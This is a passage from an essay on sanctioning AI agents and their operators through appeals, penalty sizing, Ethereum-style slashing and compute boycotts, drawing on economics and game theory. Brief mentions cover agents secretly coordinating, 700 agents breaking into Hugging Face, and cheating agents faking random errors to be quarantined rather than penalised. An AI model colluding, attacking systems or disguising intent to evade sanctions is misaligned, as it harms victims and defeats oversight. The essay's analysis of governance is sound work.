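An appeal can overturn most wrongful convictions if the second panel is independent of the first. Suppose both panels have nine judges who are each right 80 per cent of the time and decide by majority. The first convicts 1.96 per cent of innocent operators. If all of them appeal, the second upholds 1.96 per cent of those convictions, leaving about one innocent operator in 2,600 under sanction. If every convicted guilty operator also appeals, 96 per cent of the guilty are still convicted by both panels.

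An appeal from an AI panel should go to human judges, or at least to a different kind of system, because a second panel using the same model would probably repeat any mistake that led to the conviction. The appeal panel should also look at the original evidence, since a summary from the first panel could pass on its mistake.

When an operator wins an appeal, each provider that applied the sanction still has to lift it, and in the invented case there may be ten of them. They also have to correct the agent's record, or a provider that consults an old copy may refuse the agent months later. If the record is on a blockchain that nobody can rewrite, the correction would have to be a new entry that every provider knows to check. The operator should also get back its deposit and receive some compensation for lost income.

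*Resourced Authority* makes reinstatement harder for a different reason. An agent stopped by a vote must meet the higher threshold for starting. With the thresholds used earlier, an agent could be running with a lead of 36, lose the vote because of a false rumour, and regain the same lead when people learned the truth. It would still be 14 points short of the lead needed to restart. A scheme could fix this by applying the lower threshold to agents halted in error, but it would need a way to determine that an error had occurred, because the vote does not establish this.

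Rivals are the most obvious people to abuse the procedure. A competitor might be able to keep the invented agent offline for 30 days by filing one accusation after another, without ever winning a case. The agent's operator would lose $15,000 in profit and perhaps its best customers. Requiring a larger deposit from accusers would discourage this, but it would also discourage honest victims. With the six-vote rule, about 9 per cent of accusations against guilty operators fail, so an honest shop would risk losing its deposit if the scheme confiscated it after every acquittal. Confiscation makes more sense when the accuser knew the claim was false, as with forged logs. Limiting repeated accusations by the same owner would also help, if the scheme can identify owners who use several company names.

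The people who judge an agent can also abuse their power. Providers might vote against an agent that is helping customers find cheaper computing power, and in experiments some people punish others out of spite even when they gain nothing. Requiring the judges to name the rule the agent broke and publish their reasons would not prevent such abuse, but it would let an appeal panel examine the grounds for their decision.

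### Four conditions for using the power

Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, offer four conditions for governing AI through protocols, the technical rules that determine what an agent can do on a network. They are concerned with agents that nobody can hold responsible, or that keep running after their creators go to prison. Their example of the latter is Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service that continued to operate after a Dutch court sentenced one of its founders to more than five years. A protocol could instead refuse computing power to any agent without a valid identifier. Because it would do so automatically, Hu and Rong worry about who writes the rules. Each of their four conditions also applies to throttling, though they did not design them for it.

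Legitimacy means that the people who exercise power have some accepted authority to do so. Token-weighted votes have weak legitimacy, because the defrauded shop may own no tokens and the largest holders may have no connection with the case. *Resourced Authority* gives affected people a voice, but somebody must first decide who counts as affected. For a commercial agent that deals with strangers, a public court or a body created by law would have a stronger claim to decide.

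Contestability means people can challenge and change the rules. An appeal lets an operator dispute one verdict, but it may not help against a bad rule that the judges applied correctly. Hu and Rong suggest procedures for upgrading protocols, the ability to split off and run a revised version, and clauses that make rules expire. Expiry dates seem particularly suitable for automatic sanctions, because the people who wrote a threshold would have to defend it again given the mistakes it had caused.

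Hu and Rong want documentation that explains in plain language what the protocol does and what compromises its designers made. Publishing the code alone does not make the protocol transparent. An operator should also be able to find out which acts lead to a throttle, how many votes a sanction takes, and how often appeals succeed. Investigators may need to keep a detection method secret while they gather evidence, but the accused must see that evidence before the decision becomes final.

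Non-domination, a principle from republican political theory, means that nobody should hold arbitrary power over others. Hu and Rong apply it to the designers of a protocol, its rich token holders and the operators of its most powerful nodes. A scheme with fair votes can still fail this condition if one company can rewrite the software or one official holds the key that signs every compute licence.

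Hu and Rong find that no existing proposal meets all four conditions. They also expect some agents to move to more permissive blockchains, where a verdict from the first network may have no effect.

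## Setting the size and length of the penalty

If the panel convicts the hypothetical operator, it must then decide how far to throttle the agent and for how long. If the penalty is too small, the operator can accept it and keep committing breaches. A penalty that is too large wastes useful work, does more damage when the panel is wrong, and can encourage worse breaches.

### How long a cut-off has to last

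Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to do better from it than from using their time another way. In this essay, which first appeared in 1968, the expected value of an offence is

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the gain, f the loss on conviction, p the probability of conviction, and U the value the offender places on each amount of money. For an operator that cares only about the average outcome, this reduces to Y − pf, so the breach does not pay if

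pf ≥ Y

With a gain of $3,000 and a 0.3 probability of being caught, f must be at least $10,000, the same minimum as for the price of a new identity. A complete cut-off costs the operator $500 a day in lost profit, so it has to last at least 20 days if the operator keeps the $3,000. If the operator also has to repay the shop, the repayment counts towards the $10,000, and a 14-day cut-off covers the remaining $7,000.

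Doubling the probability of conviction to 0.6 would halve the necessary cut-off to ten days. The average loss would be the same, but operators may not treat the two penalties as equal. Becker notes that judges commonly believe certainty of punishment deters more than severity. He shows that, in this model, their belief implies that offenders like taking risks. An operator who likes risk would fear a likely ten-day cut-off more than an unlikely 20-day one. However, catching more offenders costs money, while lengthening a cut-off seems free. Becker suggests that this is why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished harshly but caught few offenders.

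### When half the compute is not half the penalty

At half its usual compute, the agent would bring in $750 a day and spend $500, if its income fell in proportion. The operator would lose $250 a day in profit, so the throttle would have to last 40 days.

Income often won't fall in proportion to compute, because an operator with less compute will drop its least profitable work first. Suppose the first $500 of compute brings in $950 a day and the second $500 brings in only $550. Losing the second half costs the operator $50 a day in profit, while a full cut-off costs it $500 a day. A half throttle would therefore have to last 200 days to cost the operator as much as a 20-day cut-off.

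A half throttle can also cost more than expected. If customers need answers within a second and leave when the agent slows down, the operator may lose its whole business. An operator that has already committed to paying $1,000 a day for compute loses all $1,500 of its daily income during a cut-off, so seven days would be enough. But if customers will wait, the agent can do some of the missed work afterwards and the operator loses less.

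The same cut-off also costs some operators far more than others. Becker notes that a prison sentence costs more to someone who could have earned more outside, and the same is true here. Twenty days offline would cost an operator $1 million if it makes $50,000 a day, but $100 if it makes $5 a day. A panel could set the penalty in dollars and divide by the operator's daily profit to get the number of days. However, the operator would then have a reason to exaggerate its profit, since claiming $1,000 a day instead of $500 would halve its time offline. The providers' bills would show what the agent spent on compute but not what it earned.

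### What mistakes do to deterrence

So far, an operator that behaves well has nothing to fear. Now suppose the scheme also sanctions well-behaved operators with probability q. Behaving costs an operator qf on average, while cheating brings it Y − pf. Behaving is at least as good if

−qf ≥ Y − pf

or, rearranged,

(p − q)f ≥ Y

The penalty deters only through the difference between the two probabilities. If q is 0.1 in the invented case, the difference is 0.2, so the loss must be $15,000, which is a 30-day cut-off. Stigler (1974) makes the same point in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, arguing that convicting innocent people encourages crime.

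| Probability of sanction if the operator behaves | Difference from 0.3 | Loss needed | Length of cut-off | Average loss to an honest operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | $10,000 | 20 days | $0 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | $12,000 | 24 days | $600 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | $15,000 | 30 days | $1,500 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | $30,000 | 60 days | $6,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | $60,000 | 120 days | $15,000 |
| 0.30 | 0 | No loss is enough | None works | Rises with the penalty |

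As mistakes become more common, honest operators are cut off more often and for longer each time. If the risk in the table recurred every month, an error rate of 0.2 would cost an honest operator $6,000 out of a monthly profit of about $15,000, and many would leave the scheme if they could.

Convicting on weaker evidence is a poor way to make up for this. If it raised the two probabilities from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.4 and 0.2, the cut-off would still have to last 30 days, but honest operators would lose $3,000 on average instead of $1,500. Compensation works better because an operator that clears its name and recovers everything it lost has in effect not been punished, so q falls. Stigler argues that a proper account of the cost of criminal justice would include reimbursing acquitted defendants for their defence.

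### Why not make every penalty enormous?

Banning every offender for life works badly against operators with little to lose. The argument for such bans is that a larger penalty seems to deter more people at no extra cost. In Stigler's example, a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine has an expected cost of $100, and a larger fine would raise that figure. But if the invented operator already plans to close in ten days, even a permanent ban costs it only $5,000 in profit. Its expected loss is $1,500, half of what it gains from the fraud. A ban's effect is similarly limited when operators can get new identities cheaply.

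Stigler's main objection is about marginal deterrence, his term for the extra penalty for committing a worse offence instead of a lesser one. A thief who will lose his hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. Similarly, if the penalty for every fraud were a 20-day cut-off, the invented operator would just break even on a $3,000 fraud but could expect to make $27,000 on a $30,000 one. To deter the larger fraud at the same probability of conviction, the cut-off would have to last 200 days. Investigators would probably try harder to solve the larger case, as Stigler expects of the police, and if that raised the probability to 0.6, 100 days would be enough.

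A scheme can make the same mistake with repeated breaches. If the operator commits five $3,000 frauds, each with a 0.3 probability of detection, the probability that investigators detect at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ = 0.83

If the panel then imposes a single $10,000 penalty for all the breaches, the operator expects to lose about $8,300 but gains $15,000. The penalty has to grow with the number of breaches, so investigators who catch an agent once should check its record for earlier ones.

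The problem is worst for an agent already facing the maximum penalty. If its operator learns that the shop has reported the fraud and that a permanent ban is certain, another fraud before the ban begins adds no further penalty. In the market that Tomašev and colleagues describe, a breach of trust leads immediately to the loss of credentials and stake, and there is no heavier penalty for further breaches. A scheme could give the operator a reason to stop by shortening the cut-off if the operator stops the agent, reports what happened and repays the victim. Some of the original penalty would have to remain, or operators would cheat and confess only when they were about to be caught.

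Becker raises the possibility that very severe penalties make conviction less likely, because judges and juries may be reluctant to impose them.

### Small first penalties

Graduated sanctions start small and rise with repetition or seriousness. They are among the economist Elinor Ostrom's principles for governing commons, resources that a community shares. One reason to start small is that a first breach reveals little about the operator. Stigler compares setting a penalty to estimating someone's lasting tendency to offend from a sample of their behaviour. A first offence may be almost accidental, and longer observation improves the estimate.

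A scheme that bans operators after their first detected breach may mostly ban careful ones. For example, suppose 95 per cent of operators are careful and 5 per cent are habitual cheats. The scheme detects a breach by a careful operator in 5 per cent of months, and by a cheat in 60 per cent. After one month with a detected breach, the probability that the operator is a cheat is 39 per cent. After two such months in a row, it is 88 per cent.

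Small first penalties conflict with the deterrence condition, however. A two-day cut-off costs the invented operator $1,000, so at a 0.3 probability of conviction it deters only breaches worth less than $300. The threat of a heavier second penalty adds some deterrence, but not for an operator that intends to cheat only once. A two-day cut-off may suit an agent that exceeds a request limit, but a deliberate $3,000 fraud needs a heavy penalty on the first offence.

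*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a ladder of this kind for AI agents that write and check a shared knowledge base. The steps are a warning, a rate limit, suspended privileges and a ban. Serious violations count for more, so secretly coordinating with other agents moves an agent up faster than posting poor content. The period over which violations accumulate is long enough that occasional errors alone are unlikely to move an agent up. At the higher levels, the protocol notifies the operator, who can pause the agent and fix it.

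Many agents keep no memory between tasks, so an agent may not know that it is already under sanction. Johnson therefore wants the system to enforce every restriction itself and to publish each agent's status for operators and agents to check. The first step of the ladder is a warning, which may deter an attentive operator but has no effect if the operator ignores it. Beyond the warning, Johnson relies on containment, because a rate limit slows the harm and a suspension stops it.

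Agents that seem to be broken go into quarantine instead of facing the ordinary sanctions. Their votes count for less and their contributions join a low-priority queue, but the episode does not move them up the ladder of penalties. If nobody repairs an agent within a set time, the ordinary sanctions begin.

Telling a fault from an attack is harder. Johnson treats random errors as a sign of malfunction and systematic bias as a sign of bad intent, so a cheat has a reason to add random errors to look faulty. An operator can also start the quarantine by reporting that its agent is faulty, which invites false reports just before a sanction. Limiting how many quarantines an operator can have in a year would help. Johnson tested the protocol in a simulation with 100 agents, but it never triggered the sanctions, so it provides no evidence that the ladder works. Johnson also does not specify the ladder's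 durations.

### How Ethereum punishes validators

Unlike these proposals, Ethereum's automatic penalty is already in use. To help run the blockchain, people deposit at least 32 ether (ETH), its currency, and operate a validator, a program that proposes new blocks of transactions and votes on blocks proposed by others. The penalty, called slashing, takes some or all of the deposit and expels the validator.

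*Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, a guide on Ethereum's website, lists three faults that lead to slashing: signing two different blocks for the same time slot, voting for two candidates for the same block, and casting a vote that "surrounds" an earlier one, which would in effect change the blockchain's history. In each case the validator contradicts something it has already signed. The two signed messages are all the evidence, and any computer on the network can check them. Whoever proposes the next block can include them and collect a small reward.

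The penalty has three parts. The network first destroys a fixed share of the deposit, which Ethereum's *Electra* specification sets at 1/4,096, or about 0.0078 ETH out of 32. It then takes about 36 days to remove the validator, and during that time fines it as if it were missing every vote. In 2023 those fines came to about 0.068 ETH, according to mike and barnabé (2023), in *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251*. Halfway through, on day 18, comes a "correlation penalty" that depends on how many other validators the network has slashed at around the same time. eth2book.info's *Slashing* gives the formula as

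penalty = min(B, 3SB/T)

where B is the validator's own deposit, S the total deposits of all validators slashed in the 18 days before and after, and T the total deposits on the network.

Suppose validators have deposited 40 million ETH in all. If 40 of them with 32 ETH each fail together, each loses about 0.003 ETH under the formula. If validators holding 1 per cent of all deposits fail together, each loses 0.96 ETH, and at 10 per cent each loses 9.6 ETH. At one third they lose everything. Validators with that share could stop the network from settling on a single history, because settling it takes two thirds of the deposits. Older versions of the software rounded the correlation penalty down to a whole number of ether, so small incidents usually incurred none. *Playing it Safe*, by the staking company P2P.org, explains that the Pectra upgrade made the penalty proportional for validators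 of every size.

Splitting a deposit among many validators doesn't reduce this penalty, because the formula counts their combined deposits. One validator with 2,048 ETH loses the same as 64 validators with 32 ETH each. Chaffer raises the idea of penalties for AI agents that rise steeply with the holder's stake, but an operator could avoid those by dividing its stake under several names.

The fixed part of Ethereum's penalty has changed several times. Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum* puts it at 0.25 ETH in the first version, then 0.5 ETH and 1 ETH, before a cut to 0.0078 ETH, 1/128 of the peak. Part of the reason for the cut was a plan to let operators merge many small validators into one of up to 2,048 ETH. At the old rate, a single mistake by such a validator would have cost 64 ETH immediately, which would have discouraged operators from merging. mike and barnabé proposed making the penalty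 grow more slowly with validator size, or charging a flat amount, since the network's security depends mainly on the correlation penalty.

Almost all slashings so far have been accidents. According to eth2book.info, every slashing but one seems to have happened because an operator ran the same validator's keys on two machines, perhaps so that one could take over if the other failed. The exception was an attack on a relay, a service that passes blocks to validators. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* reports that the network slashed 40 validators for conflicting votes in September 2025, and that most of the affected operators had links to the staking company Ankr. One validator lost 0.3 ETH, about $1,300 at the time. This is 38 times the current fixed penalty on 32 ETH, so the validator may have had a much larger deposit, or the figure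 may include other losses.

Strong deterrence could explain the lack of attacks, but so could few people having had the means or desire to attack. According to eth2book.info, no slashing under the older rounding rule was ever large enough to incur a correlation penalty.

The formula would be a poor model for punishing fraud by AI agents. If 1,000 operators each deposited $10,000 and one committed the $3,000 fraud, that operator would lose $30. A small penalty for a lone offender is reasonable on Ethereum because one validator can do little damage by contradicting itself, but a lone fraudster can make money. A correlation penalty makes more sense for coordinated attacks, such as the one in which 700 agents broke into Hugging Face. But many agents run on the same model, and a fault in it could make hundreds of them misbehave in the same week. Under the formula, their operators would then be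 punished as heavily as if they had conspired. This severity is useful on Ethereum because it encourages operators to use different software. It might likewise encourage operators of AI agents to use different models, but it would punish them for the model developer's mistake.

### Provable faults and disputed harm

Slashing works automatically because it punishes a validator for signing a pair of messages that breaks a rule, and the signed messages prove the breach. Once somebody sees both messages, the probability of conviction (p) is close to 1, while the probability of convicting a validator that never signed them (q) is close to 0. The penalty therefore hardly needs to exceed the gain from breaking the rule. Fraud can't be proved this way, because a signed order doesn't show what each side promised and understood.

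Even proof of a fault doesn't prove bad intent. The operators who ran the same keys twice broke the rule, but most were apparently trying to keep their validators online. eth2book.info describes the fixed penalty as unduly harsh on small operators who make this mistake, though its criticism dates from when the penalty was 1 ETH.

Conversely, a validator can take part in a theft without breaking any of the three rules. In October 2026, Protos' *MetaMask unstakes $1.4B of ETH after validator rewards stolen* reported that less than $1,000 in rewards from 18 validators run by the crypto company MetaMask had gone to an unknown address. Sending a reward to the wrong address isn't a slashable fault, because the validator may have signed only one block and nothing that conflicts with it. MetaMask responded by voluntarily withdrawing 17,000 validators, which had deposits worth $1.4 billion.

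The blockchain Solana has relied on human judgement instead. Its participants can agree to restart the network and destroy an offender's deposit, a method known as social slashing. This can cover harm that no formula anticipates, but it requires a lot of coordination after the event. According to an undated post by Helius, which provides services on Solana, no validator had ever lost its deposit this way.

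A scheme for AI agents could automate penalties for a few provable faults, such as using one compute licence on two chips or signing two contradictory bids in an auction. It would still need judges for fraud, and operators would soon learn which misconduct the automatic rules did not cover.

### A deposit now or a throttle over time

Losing a $10,000 deposit would cost the invented operator as much as a 20-day cut-off, but the scheme already holds the deposit, so it can confiscate the money in one step and pay the shop its $3,000. The operator also loses the same $10,000 regardless of how much it earns per day or how soon it plans to close.

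Unlike a fine, a cut-off destroys value instead of transferring it. Becker argues that a fine costs society almost nothing beyond the expense of collecting it, because somebody else receives the money. Most other punishments hurt people besides the offender. During a 20-day cut-off, customers go without services they would have paid $30,000 for, and the ten providers lose $20,000 in sales unless they can rent the chips to somebody else.

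An operator with enough money can replace a forfeited deposit and keep running a faulty agent, which may soon cause the same harm again. Cutting off the agent's compute, energy or network access prevents this while the cut-off lasts. The cut-off can end as soon as the operator proves that it has fixed the fault, though ending it early reduces the operator's losses and so weakens the deterrent.

Appeals also affect the two penalties differently. If the operator wins after five days, it has already lost $2,500 and perhaps some customers to the cut-off, and someone has to compensate it. A scheme that holds the deposit in escrow until the appeal is over can return it. Ethereum destroys the money at once, which is acceptable when two signatures prove the violation but would be reckless in a disputed fraud case.

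A deposit large enough to deter serious fraud could exclude small operators. With an error rate of 0.1, even the $3,000 fraud requires a $15,000 deposit, and a $30,000 fraud requires $150,000. It may therefore be sensible to combine a deposit that covers common frauds with a throttle for larger or repeated ones. If the deposit were $10,000, the remaining $5,000 of the penalty for the $3,000 fraud would require a ten-day cut-off. All ten providers would have to maintain the cut-off for the full ten days, because the operator loses less if even one keeps selling.

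## Getting providers to apply the sanction

The more the remaining seller charges, the less it reduces the operator's losses. Suppose nine of the ten providers refuse to serve the hypothetical agent during a 20-day cut-off. The tenth has enough idle chips to run the whole agent at a cost of $800 a day. With no competitors, it can charge the operator $1,200 a day for what used to cost $1,000. Its profit is then $400 a day, or $8,000 over the 20 days. Before the cut-off, it made a profit of about $20 a day on $100 in sales.

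The operator pays $200 more a day, so its daily profit falls from $500 to $300. The sanction costs it $4,000 instead of $10,000, and would have to last 50 days to cost it the full $10,000.

### What one seller can undo

The scheme could punish the tenth provider for selling. If it detects half of such sales, the penalty must exceed $16,000 to outweigh a gain of $8,000. Lengthening the sanction to make up for these sales also makes them more profitable. Over a 50-day sanction the provider would earn $20,000, so the penalty would have to exceed $40,000.

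| Daily price from the remaining seller | Operator's daily loss | Days needed to cost it $10,000 | Seller's profit over that time | Penalty the seller must expect, at 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $0 | No length is enough | $200 a day | Rises with the length |
| $1,100 | $100 | 100 | $30,000 | Over $60,000 |
| $1,200 | $200 | 50 | $20,000 | Over $40,000 |
| $1,250 | $250 | 40 | $18,000 | Over $36,000 |
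| $1,500 | $500 | 20 | $14,000 | Over $28,000 |

If only one provider sells to the agent and charges $1,500 a day, it takes all of the operator's profit. The operator then loses as much as it would under a complete cut-off, but the agent keeps running and could commit another fraud. A second seller would weaken the sanction much more, because competition would push the price back to $1,000 or lower and the operator would lose nothing, however long the sanction lasted.

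Requiring deposits from providers would cost less than paying them to keep to the boycott. Joining the boycott costs each of the ten providers about $400 in profit over 20 days, or less if it can rent the chips to somebody else, so $4,000 would compensate them all. But any of them could gain $8,000 by breaking the boycott, and matching that for all ten would cost $80,000, far more than the $3,000 fraud being punished. Instead, each provider could post a deposit of a little over $16,000 and lose it if somebody proved that it had served a sanctioned agent. At 5 per cent interest, this would cost an honest provider about $800 a year. However, a provider that could profit from 100 sanctioned agents at once would need to post $1.6 million.

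Better detection would reduce all these sums. For the 20-day sanction, a penalty of about $8,900 would be enough if the scheme caught nine sales in ten, but it would have to be $80,000 if the scheme caught only one in ten. The scheme could make test purchases from an account on the sanctions list to see which providers check it. Providers that apply the sanction would also have a reason to report a rival that had taken their customer. Neither method works well against a provider that does not know who its customer is.

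### Why small agents are harder to starve

The tenth provider can keep the agent running only because the agent needs just 20 accelerators. If each provider has 200 idle, any one of them could supply the agent, so the boycott works only if all ten join. An agent that needed 1,000 accelerators would have to find five willing providers. If it found only three, it would have 600 accelerators, so the sanction would still throttle it to 60 per cent of the compute it needs.

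A large customer also tends to be easy to notice, because someone has to plan for its capacity and negotiate its contract. Twenty accelerators would be very hard to notice in a large data centre. But a large agent offers each seller more money. At the same prices, a seller would earn $20,000 a day by supplying all 1,000 accelerators, so the penalty on sellers has to increase with the customer's size.

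Some small operators own the few machines they need, so a boycott by cloud companies does not affect them. A boycott of compute is therefore likely to be weakest against the kind of agent that commits a $3,000 fraud. It is more likely to work where few companies sell what the agent needs, as with access to the most capable models.

### Punishing those who do not punish

A provider that breaks the boycott still benefits if the other nine make fraud rarer. Benefiting from punishment while leaving its burden to others is called second-order free-riding. Each of the nine can reason in the same way, so the boycott may fail even if all ten want it to succeed.

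Game theory suggests also punishing those who fail to impose a sanction. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori (1992) studied self-interested people who keep changing partners, so someone who is cheated may never meet the cheat again. Cooperation survives because other people punish the cheat. Kandori showed that if each person carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, a community can sustain any outcome that benefits everyone.

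In *Community enforcement using modal actions* (Jindani, 2019), a label is the number of periods for which others should sanction its holder, and anyone who meets a labelled person and does not apply the sanction gets a label too. In the invented case, the conviction would label the agent for 20 days, and the tenth provider would be labelled too for selling to it. The companies that lend the provider spare capacity or carry its traffic would then refuse to deal with the provider until its label ran out, or be labelled themselves.

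This works only if the provider cares enough about its future business. Let G be its gain from serving the agent, d the probability that others find out, L its loss in each period of shunning, T the number of periods, and δ what a dollar one period from now is worth to it today. Staying in the boycott is at least as good if

G ≤ d × L × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)

Suppose a provider gains $8,000 by breaking the boycott, has a 0.5 probability of being detected, and, if detected, loses $5,000 for each 20-day period in which it is shunned. If δ is 0.9, four periods of shunning have an expected cost of about $7,700, which is slightly too little to deter the provider, while five cost about $9,200, which is enough. If δ is 0.7, even permanent shunning has an expected cost of only about $5,800. Few companies would discount money that steeply over 20 days because of interest alone, but δ also includes the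 chance that the company will still be trading, so a provider close to bankruptcy is especially likely to break the boycott.

The information requirements are heavier. Kandori assumed that something outside the model recognises each violation and updates the labels correctly. According to Jindani, he acknowledged that how to do this was perhaps the most important question he had left open. It is difficult partly because a provider that turns a customer away might be applying a verdict or harming an innocent operator, and the two look alike. To tell which, an observer needs the customer's label, which may depend on how that customer treated somebody else earlier.

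Jindani's solution is to compare each player with the majority. If everyone deals with several partners at once, a violator is someone who served a person most others refused, or refused a person most others served. If nine of ten providers refuse an agent and the tenth sells to it, the tenth can be identified as the violator without any older history. This suits a market in which each agent has several suppliers and each supplier has many customers. But it also punishes providers that have good reason to disagree with the majority. If six of the ten providers kept serving a fraudulent agent, the four that refused would be the violators.

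Jindani's arrangement still works when players occasionally make wrong moves or when some players act at random. It fails if misread records are the only source of error, because everyone then assumes that a suspicious record was misread, and nobody punishes the player.

Kandori also found that a community can cooperate without shared records through "contagion". Anyone who meets a cheat starts cheating everyone else, and the fear of a general collapse keeps people honest. *Communication and Community Enforcement* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) studies a version of this setting in which each player has a small chance of being a "bad type" who never cooperates. If any two players seldom meet, cooperation becomes impossible without explicit communication, and letting partners exchange messages restores it. In another paper, Sugaya and Wolitzky quote Kandori's own objections that contagion necessarily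 punishes innocent people and that a little noise destroys cooperation completely.

Ellison's 1994 extension of Kandori made contagion less fragile. According to *Lecture 16* (2023), a set of slides on the extension, sufficiently patient players can cooperate however much they gain by cheating or lose by being cheated, and their cooperation can survive mistakes. In one version, players use a random number that everyone sees to decide when to forgive. Cloud companies seem unlikely to adopt contagion, since each would have to abandon honest customers because of somebody else's breach.

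Shared records are more practical, as long as the people they describe cannot edit them. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2024) finds that when players can erase signals from their records, sufficiently long-lived players almost always act selfishly if that is their best choice in each encounter. A boycott register should therefore not rely on providers to report their own sales.

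*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models how private judges at the medieval Champagne fairs could make reputation effective without every trader having to know every other trader's past. A trader asks the judge whether a prospective partner has an unpaid judgment, and only those who ask can bring a complaint later. A register of sanctioned agents could use the same rule, protecting a provider against an agent's unpaid bills only if the provider had checked the register before selling to the agent.

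### The danger of enforcing the wrong rule

Punishing those who fail to punish strengthens whatever rule a group has. LessWrong's *Punishing Non-Punishers* calls the practice incredibly dangerous except against sufficiently bad crimes, since it can be extended without limit to those who fail to punish the non-punishers. The 2017 experiment *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* tested the effect on a bad rule, using a game in which contributing to the group was inefficient. If a rival got the invented agent wrongly convicted, a provider that doubted the verdict would risk its own business by refusing to apply the sanction. Providers therefore need a way to refuse openly and have their reasons reviewed before they are labelled non-punishers.

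A single strong enforcer would make much of the shunning unnecessary. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation* models a community in which ordinary people cooperate with one another and specialised enforcers punish those who do not, at some loss to themselves. If the enforcers' punishments are effective enough, the best arrangement is for them to punish an offender once, as harshly as possible, while everyone else carries on cooperating. The community stops cooperating only if the enforcers fail to punish, and the enforcers then lose the benefits of cooperation.

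Enforcers take on the burden of punishing an offender only because they expect to benefit from future cooperation. If everyone else also boycotted the offender, that benefit would shrink, so adding a boycott can weaken enforcement. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that ostracism helps when the enforcers' own punishments are weak. Their arrangement is also less prone to accidental collapse, because an ordinary person and an enforcer must both make a mistake. If each errs independently one time in 100, both err one time in 10,000.

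The issuer of compute licences could be such an enforcer for AI agents if every relevant chip needed a licence. Providers would then need a credible way to abandon an issuer that protected its friends, which would be difficult because their chips would not work without its licences. As long as most chips need no licence, the model suggests a mixture of the two.

### What people do in experiments

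People often pay to punish strangers they will not meet again, which purely selfish people would never do. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) put 112 students into groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a common project. Each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so it returned 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the contributor. In some rounds, the students could then see what each member had contributed and assign punishment points. Each point took away 10 per cent of the target's earnings for the round. The first point cost the punisher one token, and ten points cost 30 tokens in total.

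| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group for ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group, final round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New random groups each round | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New random groups, final round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In the stable groups, 82.5 per cent of students contributed everything in the final round with punishment, while 53 per cent of the same students contributed nothing in the final round without it. Students were punished more heavily the further their contributions fell below the others' average. In the stable groups, punished students who had held tokens back contributed more in the next round 89 per cent of the time. The results were similar when Fehr and Gächter made sure that no two students met twice, which rules out future gain as the motive, and they attribute the punishment to anger.

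In the opening round, groups with punishment earned about 40 per cent less than groups without it. Those with stable membership were ahead by the fourth round and gained about 20 per cent in the last, while those with changing membership took until the ninth round to get ahead and gained about 10 per cent in the last. A scheme for agents might likewise cost more than it saves until operators and providers believe in it.

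Students in the experiment can make up for one who refuses to punish, but providers in a boycott cannot make up for one who keeps selling. Suppose three students contribute everything and the fourth nothing. The fourth earns 44 tokens, instead of the 32 that contributing would have earned. Three punishment points reduce the 44 to 30.8, which makes free-riding the worse choice. Each of the other three students can assign one point, and if one refuses, another can assign two for two tokens. In a boycott, if nine of ten providers refuse to sell to the agent, they have nothing more to withhold, and the agent can buy what it needs from the tenth.

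Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, study a game closer to this problem, in which the smallest contribution determines the whole group's result. Punishment was effective in that game, even though it harmed cooperation in their version of the ordinary game. This is mildly encouraging for schemes that punish a disloyal provider. But the smallest contributor in that game also shares in the poor result, whereas a provider that breaks a boycott profits because the others keep to it.

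People sometimes punish those who cooperate. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran public goods experiments with 16 groups of participants around the world. In some places, people punished high contributors as much as low ones, and in some this cancelled the benefit of punishment. Begley, in *Human nature the world over not so fast*, reports that average contributions ranged from 29 to 90 per cent of participants' money. *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* lists students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich among those who quickly learned to cooperate, and students in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens among those who often punished generosity.

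Herrmann and colleagues found more of this spiteful punishment in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. Some of it may be revenge. A provider could also take revenge, by refusing to deal with whoever reported it. Fehr and Gächter's students never learned who had punished them. A scheme could also hide informants' identities, though a convicted provider still needs to see the evidence.

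It is unclear how far any of this applies to companies. A student who gives up a few tokens in anger spends their own money and answers to nobody, whereas a sales manager who turns away $1,200 a day has targets to meet, and an automated sales system feels no anger. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* offers some hope about people, since it suggests that those who shirk their contributions do not necessarily shirk punishing. It seems safer to assume that companies will apply a sanction when a contract, a deposit or the law makes it worthwhile.

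### Guilds, states, file-sharers and spammers

Rulers in medieval Europe could seize merchants' goods. *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) argues that merchant guilds emerged partly to let rulers make a believable promise not to. One merchant's refusal to return would do little harm to a busy trading city, but a guild could organise an embargo by all its members. The embargo made goods scarce in the city, so anyone who smuggled them in could charge more. A provider has the same temptation to keep supplying an agent that the others have throttled. On this account, the guild therefore had to discipline its own members as well.

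von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, dispute that last step. In their version, guilds had to be able to restrict membership, but needed no internal enforcement. The two accounts suggest different designs for providers, one based on penalties and the other on a closed circle of sellers. Compute is a poor fit for a closed circle as long as new companies can enter the market and buy chips. A ruler also could not move the city to avoid an embargo, while an operator can often move an agent.

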